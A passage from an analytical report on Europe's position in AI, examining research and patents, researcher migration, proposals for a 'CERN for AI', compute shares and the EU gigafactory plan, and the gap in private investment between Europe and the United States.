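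The publication shares look low because Stanford HAI couldn't assign 39 percent of the papers to any country. If those papers were distributed like the rest, Europe's share would be about 18 percent and that of the United States 12 percent, which is closer to what Dombrovskis said. China's would be about 29 percent, so comparing Europe only with the United States makes Europe's position look stronger. China also leads in the most influential work, with 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

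Europe is weak in patents and models. European research attracts almost as many citations as Chinese research, but European AI patents attract only about 4 percent of patent citations. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, partly because inventors tend to cite patents from their own country and partly because European law is stricter about software patents. Even so, the pattern fits the old complaint that others commercialise Europe's discoveries. It also fits the way companies now make AI, with industry alone producing 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and universities alone producing one. A region whose strength lies in its universities will produce few notable models even if its science is excellent.

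Open-source software is a partial exception. Europe is not far behind the United States in the number of projects with at least ten endorsements from other developers, but the most popular projects are disproportionately American. China's share is probably undercounted because many Chinese developers use domestic platforms.

Europe also has companies that lead or nearly lead in a particular kind of AI but don't appear in counts of general-purpose language models. DeepL has competed with Google in translation for years, ElevenLabs is among the best-known makers of synthetic voices, and Black Forest Labs, a German company whose founders helped create Stable Diffusion, makes image generators.

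It is uncertain how long such companies can keep their advantage. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* that general-purpose models already beat specialised ones at translation, finding software bugs and diagnosing illness. It concludes that Europe's preference for sector-specific AI has left the continent vulnerable. The studies it cites date from 2023 and compare individual systems on individual tasks, so they don't show that every specialised company will lose. Such a company can also build on another company's general model and compete on data, reliability or knowledge of its customers. But DeepL is clearly more exposed than a company whose product a general model can't yet imitate.

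### Where the researchers go

The signatories worry that Europe trains researchers who then work for non-European companies. Stanford HAI, using data from the company Zeki Data, reports about 220,500 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025. The eight EU countries in the data (Germany, France, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Finland and Denmark) had about 120,500 in total. Per capita, Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands had more than the United States, while France and Italy had less than half the US number.

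The EU has more than half as many AI specialists as the United States but almost none of the notable models. A shortage of trained people can't explain a difference of that size, though a shortage of people who have led very large training runs might explain part of it. Few Europeans can get that experience without joining one of a handful of companies.

The same data show little net emigration. Stanford HAI reports net flows (arrivals minus departures) as twelve-month averages, which appear to be in people per month. In 2025 the United States gained 26 a month, the United Kingdom about 5 and Spain between 2 and 3. Germany lost between 2 and 3 a month and the Netherlands nearly 2, while France's arrivals and departures were almost equal. Added up over a year, the eight EU countries together lost about 14 people out of 120,500.

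That total is too reassuring. It would be the same if 14 people left and nobody arrived, or if 1,014 left and 1,000 arrived, and it counts a famous researcher the same as a beginner. The data don't follow people from the place where they trained, so they don't show what share of Europe's new PhDs end up in California. A French researcher who joins Google's Paris office hasn't emigrated but still works for an American company. The eight countries also exclude Sankowski's own and the rest of central and eastern Europe, where the losses may well be larger.

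A more useful finding for EU policy is that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. America's net gain peaked at about 325 a month in 2022, more than twelve times the 2025 figure. Some of the people who would once have moved there are presumably now open to offers from elsewhere, but judging by its net flows, Europe has done little so far to attract them.

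### What a flagship institution would do

The letter proposes to address this problem by funding elite AI institutions modelled on the ELLIS Institutes. ELLIS began in 2018 as a network of machine-learning researchers who feared that Europe was losing its best people to American companies. It still consists mostly of research groups at existing universities. Its doctoral students have supervisors in two countries and spend time in both. The ELLIS Institutes employ their own researchers, give them long-term funding and let them choose their subjects. Schölkopf's institute in Tübingen started with €100 million from a private foundation.

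This arrangement is good for keeping scientists who want time and independence. It isn't designed to produce a frontier model, which takes engineers, a common plan and enormous amounts of compute. The new institutions would still be research institutes, although the signatories want them to work closely with European companies, presumably so that the companies can turn the research into products.

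The Commission announced its own project, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), in 2025 and launched a pilot that November. RAISE is a virtual institute that pools researchers, data, computing time and money without putting everyone in one place. It aims both to improve AI itself and to help chemists, doctors and climate scientists use it. The second aim is probably easier for a virtual institute to achieve because the scientists and their laboratories are already spread across the continent.

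The Centre for Future Generations wanted something bolder and saw RAISE as a chance to create the research part of a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries run together. A central hub would bring together elite researchers and a large amount of compute to work on general-purpose models, with an emphasis on making them trustworthy. Programme directors would also fund teams across Europe to solve specific problems by a deadline, and could move money quickly if a team failed. This second part follows the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency that financed the early internet. The institution would be legally independent of the Commission so that it could pay competitive salaries. It would become the main user of the public share of the gigafactories' compute, though it could start on rented machines before the gigafactories open.

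The think tank bases its case for a central hub on how successful AI companies work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all combined large amounts of compute with dense groups of excellent researchers. Even DeepSeek, the Chinese company famous for its efficiency, relied on infrastructure worth billions of dollars. The think tank argues that if Europe divides its people and machines among many sites, none will be large enough, and the best researchers will keep leaving for places that are.

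The argument for concentration is convincing for training large models. A training run needs thousands of processors working together, and ten clusters a tenth of the size cannot replace one large cluster. The argument is less convincing for institutions because it is based only on successful ones. Many other companies have gathered talented people and expensive chips in one place and produced nothing notable. Mistral has also concentrated its efforts and still trails. Concentration looks necessary for a frontier model, but Europe would also need enough money, good management and some luck.

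The comparison with CERN is imperfect because no company builds particle colliders, so a physicist who wants to use the biggest one has to go to Geneva. A public AI hub would have to compete for researchers with private companies, which may offer more compute and far higher pay. University and nonprofit laboratories produced very few of 2025's notable models. The think tank partly answers this problem by having the hub work on safety, which companies neglect. It says the AI industry spends only about 2 percent of its research budget on safety, while other industries spend 50 to 90 percent. Researchers who care about reliability might accept lower pay to work on it full time, and European manufacturers and drug companies could use the results.

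There are also good reasons to spread money. Nobody knows which idea will matter in five years, and 20 independent groups are less likely to all make the same mistake than researchers in one large group. Students need good teachers near them. A single hub in Paris or Munich would draw researchers from Sofia and Lisbon just as California does, and the governments of Bulgaria and Portugal would help pay for it. Since every government has to agree to the EU budget, a plan that helps only two or three countries might not be approved.

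The gains from concentration are greatest for large training runs and the engineering teams that prepare them, so it would make sense to put these at one or two sites chosen on merit. Doctoral training and exploratory research lose much less from being spread out, and ELLIS already has a workable way of connecting them. Researchers from smaller countries could spend a year or two at a central site and return with experience they can't currently get at home. The danger in negotiations among 27 governments is that each will want its own flagship site, which would repeat the pattern of the national models on a larger scale.

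## Computing capacity and the gigafactory plan

Training a frontier model at one or two European sites would take tens of thousands of chips at each, and Europe has a small share of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States, about 10 percent is in China (including chips that China makes itself), and about 5 percent is in the EU. Mario Draghi, the former European Central Bank president and author of an influential 2024 report on European competitiveness, gave a slightly lower figure in a September essay, as reported in 冯 (2026), *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, also puts Europe's share at roughly 5 percent. On these figures, the United States has about 14 times as much AI compute as the EU, but its economy is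 only about one and a half times as large.

Epoch AI's estimate relies mainly on customs records. Taiwan's records cover most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips because companies package almost all of them there (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*).

The method's weakness is that chips don't always stay where they are first shipped. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with roughly $3 billion of smuggling. Companies in Europe can buy chips legally, so they don't need to smuggle them, but ordinary re-exports could still distort the European figure. For example, a server that clears customs in Rotterdam may go on to Norway, which isn't in the EU. An error of one percentage point would amount to a fifth of the European share, though it would hardly affect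 the American one.

### Why other sources give other figures

Estimates of China's share of AI computing capacity range from 5 to 18 percent, depending on the measure. The 18 percent figure comes from 何's account of Epoch AI's data and is based on the number of chips. The 5 percent figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* and covers the compute that Chinese companies own. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), added up the performance of the large AI machines it identified.

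| Measure | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | 18% | 何 |
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, 2025 | 15% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Electrical power of AI computing capacity | 11% | Europe 2031 |
| Compute that has ended up in China since 2022 | 10% | Epoch AI |
| Compute that Chinese companies own, end of 2025 | 5% | Epoch AI |

Chinese chips are weaker on average than American ones and need more electricity for the same work. China's computing capacity therefore looks larger when measured in chips or gigawatts than when measured in calculations.

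Smuggling probably explains much of the gap between Epoch AI's figures of 10 percent and 5 percent for China. Both measure computing power, but the lower one, which is based on ownership, leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, with a median estimate of 660,000. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the median would add about 4 percentage points and bring China to roughly 9 percent. The full range would put China at about 7 to 15 percent.

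Lists of known machines are likely to undercount China's, because China publishes little about them. The Federal Reserve (2026) used such a list to compare regions and treats its Chinese figures as a lower bound.

Estimates of the EU's computing capacity are more consistent. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025) reported that the United States had 17 times the EU's capacity. If the American share was about three-quarters, the EU had a little over 4 percent.

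Europe compares much better by number of data centres than by computing capacity. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists the EU, the United States and China together as home to more than half of the world's most powerful data centres. But these sites differ enormously in capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

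The signatories' claim that the gap is widening is also fairly well supported for compute. The United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何, more than its average since 2022. Europe 2031 notes that analysts put Europe's share at 6 to 7 percent in early 2025, so it may have slipped by a point or two, though different methods could explain so small a change. The absolute gap has certainly grown, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 alone.

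### Where the chips stand, who owns them and who uses them

Europe's 5 percent is a share by location, and location reveals little about who owns the chips or who may use them.

Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre in Sweden with 100,000 chips. It rents 90,000 of them to an AI developer in San Francisco and 10,000 to European companies. Europe has 100,000 of these chips if they are counted by location, 10,000 if they are counted by use, and none if they are counted by ownership.

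This invented case is probably close to reality. Draghi writes that most data centres now under construction in Europe serve American technology giants. Newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, such as Nscale, also sell most of their European capacity to American buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

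An American-owned data centre in Sweden still has some value for Europeans. It is subject to European law, and its owner can't easily move it to the United States during a dispute. European customers can rent capacity there and keep their data nearby. But the owner decides who gets the chips when they are scarce, and also has to obey American law.

AI developers often rent computing capacity instead of owning it. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. Chinese companies rent machines outside China, which American export rules generally allow. A European developer with enough money could also rent. The price and length of the contract would matter more to it than the owner's nationality, but a government that fears being cut off has good reason to care who owns the machines.

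The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) sides with the government on this question. It wants the EU to reject bids for AI gigafactories from consortia that non-European cloud giants dominate or control. That would keep control in Europe but also limit the role of the companies with the most money and experience.

### The arithmetic of 15 percent

On 30 November the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, recommended that Europe raise its share of the world's AI compute from under 5 percent to 15 percent in 2030, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). Aghion and Vestager's group had proposed the same target in September.

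Because the target is a share of world capacity, Europe's capacity has to grow faster than the world's, which is already growing very fast. If world capacity doubled every year for four years, it would grow 16-fold. To triple its share over that period, Europe would have to expand its own capacity 48-fold, or about 2.6-fold each year.

World capacity is growing faster than that. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that it grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it would grow 46-fold in four years, and Europe's capacity would need to grow 137-fold. Europe 2031, which measures capacity in gigawatts, puts current world growth at about 2.2-fold a year.

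| World growth per year | World growth over four years | Growth Europe needs over four years | Growth Europe needs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | 16-fold | 48-fold | 2.6 times |
| 2.2 times | 23-fold | 70-fold | 2.9 times |
| 2.6 times | 46-fold | 137-fold | 3.4 times |

In every row, Europe's capacity has to grow each year by a factor about 1.32 times the world's to roughly triple its share of world capacity in four years (1.32⁴ ≈ 3).

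Growth in the world's computing capacity will probably slow. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. Europe 2031 forecasts that annual growth in total capacity will fall to 1.25 times by 2031.

The multiple of 137 is so large partly because Europe starts with so little computing capacity. In all three cases, Europe would need 15 or 16 percent of the capacity that the world adds over the four years. If all chips are equally powerful, that is about one new chip in six, compared with about one in twenty now.

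Because computing capacity is growing so fast, today's stock will soon be a small part of the total, so Europe can make up for past neglect more easily than for further delay. If world capacity doubles every year and Europe's share stays at 5 percent until the end of 2028, Europe would need 18 percent of all capacity added in 2029 and 2030 to reach a 15 percent share by the end of 2030. If its share stayed at 5 percent for another year, it would need 25 percent of the capacity added in 2030.

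Europe 2031, which uses a slightly later date, forecasts that AI compute worldwide will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. Fifteen percent of that would be 55 gigawatts. Existing and announced projects would give Europe almost 21 gigawatts, or slightly above 5 percent, after a temporary rise to 8 percent in 2028. To reach 15 percent, Europe would therefore have to complete all of these projects and build another 34 gigawatts.

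AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) lists 101 known projects, but the ten largest account for more than half of the planned capacity, so cancelling two or three of those could change the total noticeably. AI World also notes that planned capacity grows 15-fold by 2031 in both the United States and Europe, so the ratio between them will stay the same if both carry out their plans.

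### From InvestAI to seven gigafactories

The EU's own contribution is its plan for AI gigafactories. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for up to five gigafactories. The Commission then asked informally for expressions of interest and received 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories* reports that the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, agreed to help turn proposals into projects that banks would finance, and might also lend to them.

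The plan now covers seven sites and about €30 billion, so the average per site has hardly changed. Up to €10 billion would come from the EU and national governments, and at least €20 billion from private investors (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). According to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*, up to four projects can receive as much as €500 million each from the EU, and three larger ones up to €1 billion each. The EU would therefore pay at most €5 billion, and national governments would have to provide about another €5 billion to reach the €10 billion.

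EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and European governments jointly buy supercomputers, opened the formal call on 30 July 2026. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC and several participating states will buy computing time from the consortia that build and run the gigafactories. The public money works much like a large advance order, and EuroHPC will not own the gigafactories.

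This design fits Draghi's view that scattered demand is the main obstacle to building data centres in Europe. Investors want long contracts before they pay for a data centre. American cloud companies and AI laboratories can sign such contracts, but European firms often buy compute a year at a time because they don't know how quickly they will adopt AI. Draghi wants large companies to pool their orders. His example is a group including ASML, Capgemini and Amadeus that has promised to buy compute from Mistral for several years, which helps Mistral finance one gigawatt of capacity by 2030.

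Consortia submit their bids in a single stage. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires each site to have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful of the 19 AI factories, the smaller computing centres that the EU already supports. Bidders must also show that they have enough power and use energy and water efficiently. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, written before the call opened, describes a ranking in which the best bids receive the available money and other acceptable bids may go on a reserve list. A government commits money to a site in its own country and owes nothing if EuroHPC JU doesn't choose that site.

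The timetable therefore depends on many national budgets, and it has already slipped twice. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December and then, for Lot 1, one of the call's two parts, to 4 February 2027. It said member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and commit the money. The deadline for Lot 2 remained 3 December, so reports that the whole call had moved to February were wrong. 陈 quotes Jan Kavalírek, a former Czech AI envoy who worked on his country's bid, as saying some documents had obviously not arrived on time.

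A gigafactory should start operating within 18 months of its consortium signing the contract, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion*. If the consortia sign in mid-2027, the last sites should open around the end of 2028, leaving two years to reach the 15 percent target.

The gigafactories would contribute little to that target. In 2025 the Commission spoke of about 100,000 advanced chips per site, so seven sites would hold about 700,000. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

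Critics often say that much of InvestAI's money was repackaged. Companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion of the €200 billion through a separate initiative. The Commission said its first contributions would come from existing programmes, such as those for research and digital technology. The gigafactory call also draws on the current long-term budget, according to EuroHPC JU.

The Commission responds that public money reduces the risk for private investors and so attracts much larger sums, in this plan two private euros for every public one. As with the letter's fourth premise, the actual ratio may be lower. Using existing money can still be sensible if a gigafactory does more good than what the money would otherwise have funded, but someone else who expected EU funding gets less.

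### Electricity, permits and chip supply

Draghi reports that a data centre takes 24 months to build in the United States and 42 months in Germany, mainly because permits and grid connections take longer. The extra 18 months is a long delay for AI developers, whose chips lose value as better ones come out.

Electricity prices make it at least twice as expensive to build and run a data centre in parts of Europe as in China. In Sweden, however, an AI data centre costs only about a tenth more than in China, which is probably one reason most of Europe's AI compute is in the Nordic countries. Europe 2031 forecasts that France, with its nuclear power, will have 37 percent of European capacity by 2031. It also suggests reusing old industrial sites in countries such as Germany and Poland. Some of these sites already have grid connections of a gigawatt or more.

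Data centres account for about 3 percent of the EU's electricity demand, according to 陈. Running 55 gigawatts of AI compute in Europe at full power all year would use about 480 terawatt-hours, nearly a fifth of the EU's current electricity consumption. On the same basis, the 21 gigawatts in existing and announced projects would use about 7 percent.

Construction would also have to speed up. MSP Channel's *The evolution of Europe's data centre landscape* puts European data centre capacity of all kinds at about 10.5 gigawatts in 2023 and 14.8 in 2025, an increase of roughly 2 gigawatts a year. Europe 2031 projects 2 gigawatts of AI compute at the end of this year, and reaching 55 in 2031 would require adding more than 10 gigawatts a year for AI alone.

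Data Centre Review's *Europe’s share of global data centre capacity set to fall by 2030* argues that, besides attracting investors, governments would have to support new power plants, strengthen the grid and give projects a clearer route to a connection. Draghi adds that residents worry about higher energy bills and environmental damage. He wants data centres to pay for the grid costs they cause, use clean power and share some of their profits locally. These conditions might win local support, but they would also make European sites more expensive.

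A site with power and permits still needs chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Europe 2031 says the supply chain is already close to its limit, so more data centres in Europe would mostly redirect chips from other places. In the paper's ambitious scenario, Europe's share reaches 15 percent by 2031 and the American share falls by about nine percentage points. American companies would own part of the extra capacity in Europe, so Europe could reach a target based on location without owning much more compute.

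The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give the gigafactories access to chips, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. Such letters usually don't oblige the seller to deliver a set number of chips by a set date. But Europe has some bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

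### Compute and algorithms

Europe's chip shortage would matter less if better methods could make up for it. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. He added that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outside estimates had typically been too high.

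At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 100,000 H100 chips would perform 10^26 operations in about a month. One gigafactory of the size the Commission described in 2025 could therefore complete a training run that large if its other users' work were postponed.

Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from an American non-profit institute, achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers did this by carefully selecting and cleaning the training data. The results show that a small developer can sometimes make up for a lack of hardware with better methods, although similar scores on several tests don't make the two models equal.

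Yet Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with his view of algorithms, because researchers usually find better algorithms through experiments, which require compute. Many ideas fail, and some work on small models but not on large ones. A laboratory with ten times as many chips can test more ideas, and at a more realistic scale. Developers therefore have to pay for experiments as well as the final training run.

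Developers and their customers also need compute to run finished models, so Europe would still need a great deal of capacity if it gave up on building frontier models and only used AI. It could rent this capacity abroad, but Draghi fears that some European companies would then avoid AI because they couldn't keep their data in Europe.

China's record suggests that AI performance doesn't depend only on compute. Chinese companies own about 5 percent of the world's AI compute, or roughly 9 percent with smuggled chips, and Europe hosts about 5 percent. Yet in October, four Chinese companies had better open-weight models than Mistral. The difference in compute looks too small to explain this, but Europe's share overstates what its developers can use. Much of the capacity in Europe serves American customers, while Chinese companies control the chips they own and can rent more abroad. The 3,800 processors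 used for Mistral's Large 4 are a very small share of those in Europe. European developers may therefore need money to rent chips at least as urgently as they need more chips in Europe.

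## Private investment and why AI companies leave Europe

European developers have much less money to spend on chips and staff than American ones, and the gap grew very quickly in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies that year, $20.9 billion into European ones and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones. Europe attracted about 70 percent more than China, while the United States attracted 13.7 times as much as Europe. On this measure, the signatories are right that Europe trails the United States but wrong that it trails China.

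| Private AI investment | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, in billions of dollars | 285.9 | 20.9 | 12.4 |
| Growth since 2024 | 160% | 7% | 32% |
| 2024, calculated from the growth rate | 110 | 19.5 | 9.4 |
| Generative AI only, 2025 | 163.6 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

Stanford HAI's figure for Europe includes $5.9 billion invested in Britain. Without that, companies in the EU received at most $15 billion, and the American total is 19 times as large. The American economy is about one and a half times the size of the EU's, so relative to output the United States invested about 13 times as much. Dividing the original ratio of 13.7 by 1.5 would understate the gap, at about 9, because it would count Britain's investment but not its economy.

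The signatories' best evidence that the gap is widening is the difference in growth rates. American companies attracted 5.6 times as much investment as European ones in 2024 and 13.7 times as much in 2025. Investment in European companies grew by only 7 percent over that year.

Most of the gap is in generative AI, the systems that produce text, images or code, where the American total is 51 times the European one. In all other AI it is about 7 times as large, which is much closer to what one would expect given Europe's weaker venture capital industry.

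### Giant rounds and missing money

A few very large deals inflate the American total. OpenAI alone raised $40 billion in March 2025, almost twice what all European AI companies received that year, and Anthropic raised $13 billion in September. Without those two rounds, the United States would still have attracted about 11 times as much as Europe. Investment was also concentrated in California, which received $218 billion (The Next Web, 2026). The other 49 states shared about $68 billion, a little over three times the European total.

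Europe trails the United States by much less in the number of AI companies than in investment. Stanford HAI counts 1,953 newly funded AI companies in the United States and 453 in just six European countries (Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Switzerland and Spain), so the United States had at most 4.3 times as many as Europe. Europeans start AI companies and find early investors, but the large later rounds are mostly American, which fits the signatories' emphasis on scale-ups.

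Stanford HAI's figures cover venture capital and similar private funding. They leave out what large firms spend on AI from their own revenue, such as Google's spending on Gemini or Alibaba's on Qwen. They also leave out Chinese state money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly over those years, that is nearly $8 billion a year, which would bring China's 2025 total to about $20 billion, roughly level with Europe. The true figure is probably higher, because the state has spent more in recent years. In March 2025, China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies.

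So Europe may not actually lead China in funding. But roughly equal outside funding can't explain why China's best open-weight models are ahead of Mistral's. A more likely explanation is that China has large technology companies with revenue to spend, while Europe has few.

DW's *AI: Why Europe is falling behind, and how it can catch up* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the American companies Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest $650 billion in data centres in 2026. That is more in one year than the €500 billion that von der Leyen thinks Europe needs in total. The National gives a lower figure of $450 billion for the same four companies plus Oracle, probably because it counts only their spending on AI.

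Adding either figure to the $285.9 billion would count some of the same money twice. Suppose investors give a start-up $10 billion, the start-up pays a cloud company $8 billion for computing, and the cloud company spends that $8 billion on chips. Adding the investment to the chip purchases gives $18 billion, but investors put in only $10 billion. The overlap is large because developers such as OpenAI spend much of what they raise on rented compute. The private investment figure also assigns money to the recipient company's country, while American technology companies build data centres all over the world. Google, for example, is investing $6.4 billion in Germany between 2026 and 2029.

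### How a start-up comes to leave

Founders usually have more than one reason for leaving Europe. A hypothetical company in Lisbon, for example, has 30 employees, sells AI software to hospitals and raised its first €5 million in Portugal.

A company in Lisbon needs experienced engineers but can't match Google's salaries, so it offers them stock options. In a country that taxes options when employees use them, an engineer who pays €10,000 for shares worth €110,000 owes tax on the €100,000 gain. At a rate of 40 percent, she needs €40,000 in cash, although she can't yet sell the shares and they may become worthless. A rival in a country that taxes the gain only when she sells the shares can make her the same offer without this problem. If the Lisbon company opens an office in Munich or Milan, it also has to learn another set of rules.

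Then it looks for large customers. Portugal has a limited number of hospitals, and the public ones may prefer suppliers with a long record. Selling in Germany and France means dealing with two more legal systems. France Digitale's *Joint Statement in Digital Strategic Autonomy by European Tech Organisations* (2025) reasonably argues that large corporations can easily absorb the cost of 27 legal frameworks, while small companies can't. In the United States, the company could reach a much larger market after setting up once, although American states have their own rules too.

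The decisive moment often comes when the company needs, say, €200 million to expand. Venture capital funds spread their risk, so a fund of €400 million might put no more than €40 million into one company. The founders would need five such funds to agree on a price and on board seats. An American fund with $5 billion could provide the whole sum. It may ask for an American parent company, because its lawyers know American law and it hopes to sell the shares in New York. The founders then set up a company in Delaware that owns the one in Lisbon. The engineers can stay, but the legal seat has moved, and the chief executive and sales team may follow.

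European venture funds are small partly because the kinds of investors that supply most of the money for American funds supply little in Europe. Many European countries pay pensions mainly out of current workers' contributions, which leaves no large pool to invest. Draghi's 2024 report put pension assets at 32 percent of GDP in the EU and 142 percent in the United States. Insurers must hold extra capital against risky shares, which discourages them from investing. Small venture funds also struggle to attract pension money, which keeps them small. A pension fund with €50 billion won't spend months examining a venture fund that can accept only €5 million from it.

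Banks can't fill the gap because, as DW explains, many start-ups fail and leave nothing a bank could seize. Marlene Schörner, who studies financial markets at the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin, told the broadcaster that differing bankruptcy laws also put investors off, because they want to know whether they can get their money back. An investor who understands French bankruptcy law would have to learn Portuguese bankruptcy law before investing in a company in Lisbon.

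Infrastructure is another reason to move. 陈 reports that Nokia's chief executive, Justin Hotard, warned before the Dublin meeting that companies and developers would go wherever the networks and data centres were. Nokia sells network equipment, so Hotard has an interest in this argument. It is plausible for developers who need guaranteed access to large clusters, but matters less for those who can rent machines remotely.

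### How many companies move

According to Draghi's report, 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 reached a value of $1 billion. Of these, 40 (27 percent) moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States.

The figure of a quarter covers start-ups of every kind, nearly all founded before the generative AI boom, so it doesn't show what share of European AI companies leave. It also counts only companies that became very valuable. If moving to the United States makes success more likely, companies that moved will be overrepresented among them. A change of headquarters is also weak evidence of where people work. A useful count for AI would follow all the companies founded in a given year and record separately when each one moved its legal seat, its management and most of its staff. Without this, nobody can say how many departures a 28th regime or larger European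 funds would prevent.

Some companies raise large sums without leaving Europe. Mistral is still based in Paris after raising €3 billion in September, although Samsung led the round. That round equals roughly a sixth of what European AI companies raised in 2025, so Europe's total for 2026 will also depend heavily on a few deals.

Other AI companies stay in Europe but are sold to foreign owners. The Finnish entrepreneur Peter Sarlin sold his company Silo AI to the American chipmaker AMD for $665 million, and the proceeds helped to finance several other companies. John Thornhill (2026), in *على أوروبا إنشاء «آلة تمويل» للذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Financial Times column that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, reports that Sarlin's family investment office has since backed a new generation of AI start-ups, including Lovable, CuspAI and AMI Labs.

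### One company law and one capital market

The 28th regime would deal with part of the problem, because an investor could learn its rules once and use them for companies in Lisbon, Tallinn and Vienna. Von der Leyen promised such a regime in January 2026 under the name "EU Inc.", but The54 were still asking for it in October, so founders evidently couldn't use it yet.

Its value will depend on what governments agree to include. A regime limited to registration, shares and shareholders' rights would save legal fees but leave the Lisbon engineer with the same tax bill. EU tax laws normally need the agreement of all 27 governments, and many governments are also protective of their own employment and bankruptcy law. National governments can also complicate common rules by adding their own requirements to EU law. In August, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference* (von der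 Leyen, 2026) called on member states to stop this practice, known as "gold-plating".

The Commission's main programme for capital is the savings and investments union, which aims to make it easier to invest Europeans' savings across borders. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, said in May that households have €12 trillion in savings, mostly in property and government bonds. The National puts European savings at about €10 trillion. Much of that is invested abroad, some of it in American AI.

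Von der Leyen said in August that the Commission's proposals to integrate and supervise European markets could unlock €470 billion of additional investment. Member states hoped for a deal by the end of 2026. This money would be for the whole economy, so AI companies would have to compete for it with housebuilders and battery makers. Schörner calls the programme basically a rebranding of the older capital markets union, which made little progress because governments didn't want to give up control of their financial markets. Supporters reply that doubts about the United States as a partner have changed the politics. That may be true, but Tech Policy Press' *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Startups on Stage* reports that at an earlier summit on digital sovereignty, ministers talked about channelling savings to European companies without giving specifics.

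The bigger problem is that European savings already go to American AI companies. Investors presumably have enough money to invest in Europe but expect better returns in the United States, where a successful company can grow faster and is easier to sell. If so, a larger market for European companies will help more than a larger supply of European capital, and putting too much money into too few good companies would mainly raise their price.

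### Whose savings are at risk

Pension savers have good reason to be wary of venture capital. Most start-ups disappoint, fees are high, and investors often can't get their money out for ten years. A venture fund may make nearly all its profit from one or two companies, so an average fund can do much worse than a good one. Founders and fund managers would benefit most from a change in the rules, but savers would have smaller pensions if the investments did badly.

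The usual reply is that a small share is enough, since 1 percent of €10 trillion is €100 billion, more than five times the private investment that European AI companies received in 2025. If a pension fund put 1 percent into start-ups and lost it all, its members would lose 1 percent of their pension savings, while a few big successes could more than make up for the failures. This is a good reason to let pension funds invest and to remove rules that penalise small, diversified holdings, but not to force funds to invest, because their duty is to their members rather than to Europe's technology industry.

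At the employers' conference where von der Leyen spoke, Beatrice Cossa-Dumurgier of the online bank Revolut proposed funding AI through a European version of the Livret A, a tax-free French savings account that is capped at €22,950 and helps finance social housing. But Livret A savers can withdraw their money at any time and have a state guarantee, while start-ups need money for years and may lose it. Either taxpayers would therefore have to cover the losses or savers would have to accept a much riskier account.

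### Governments as first customers

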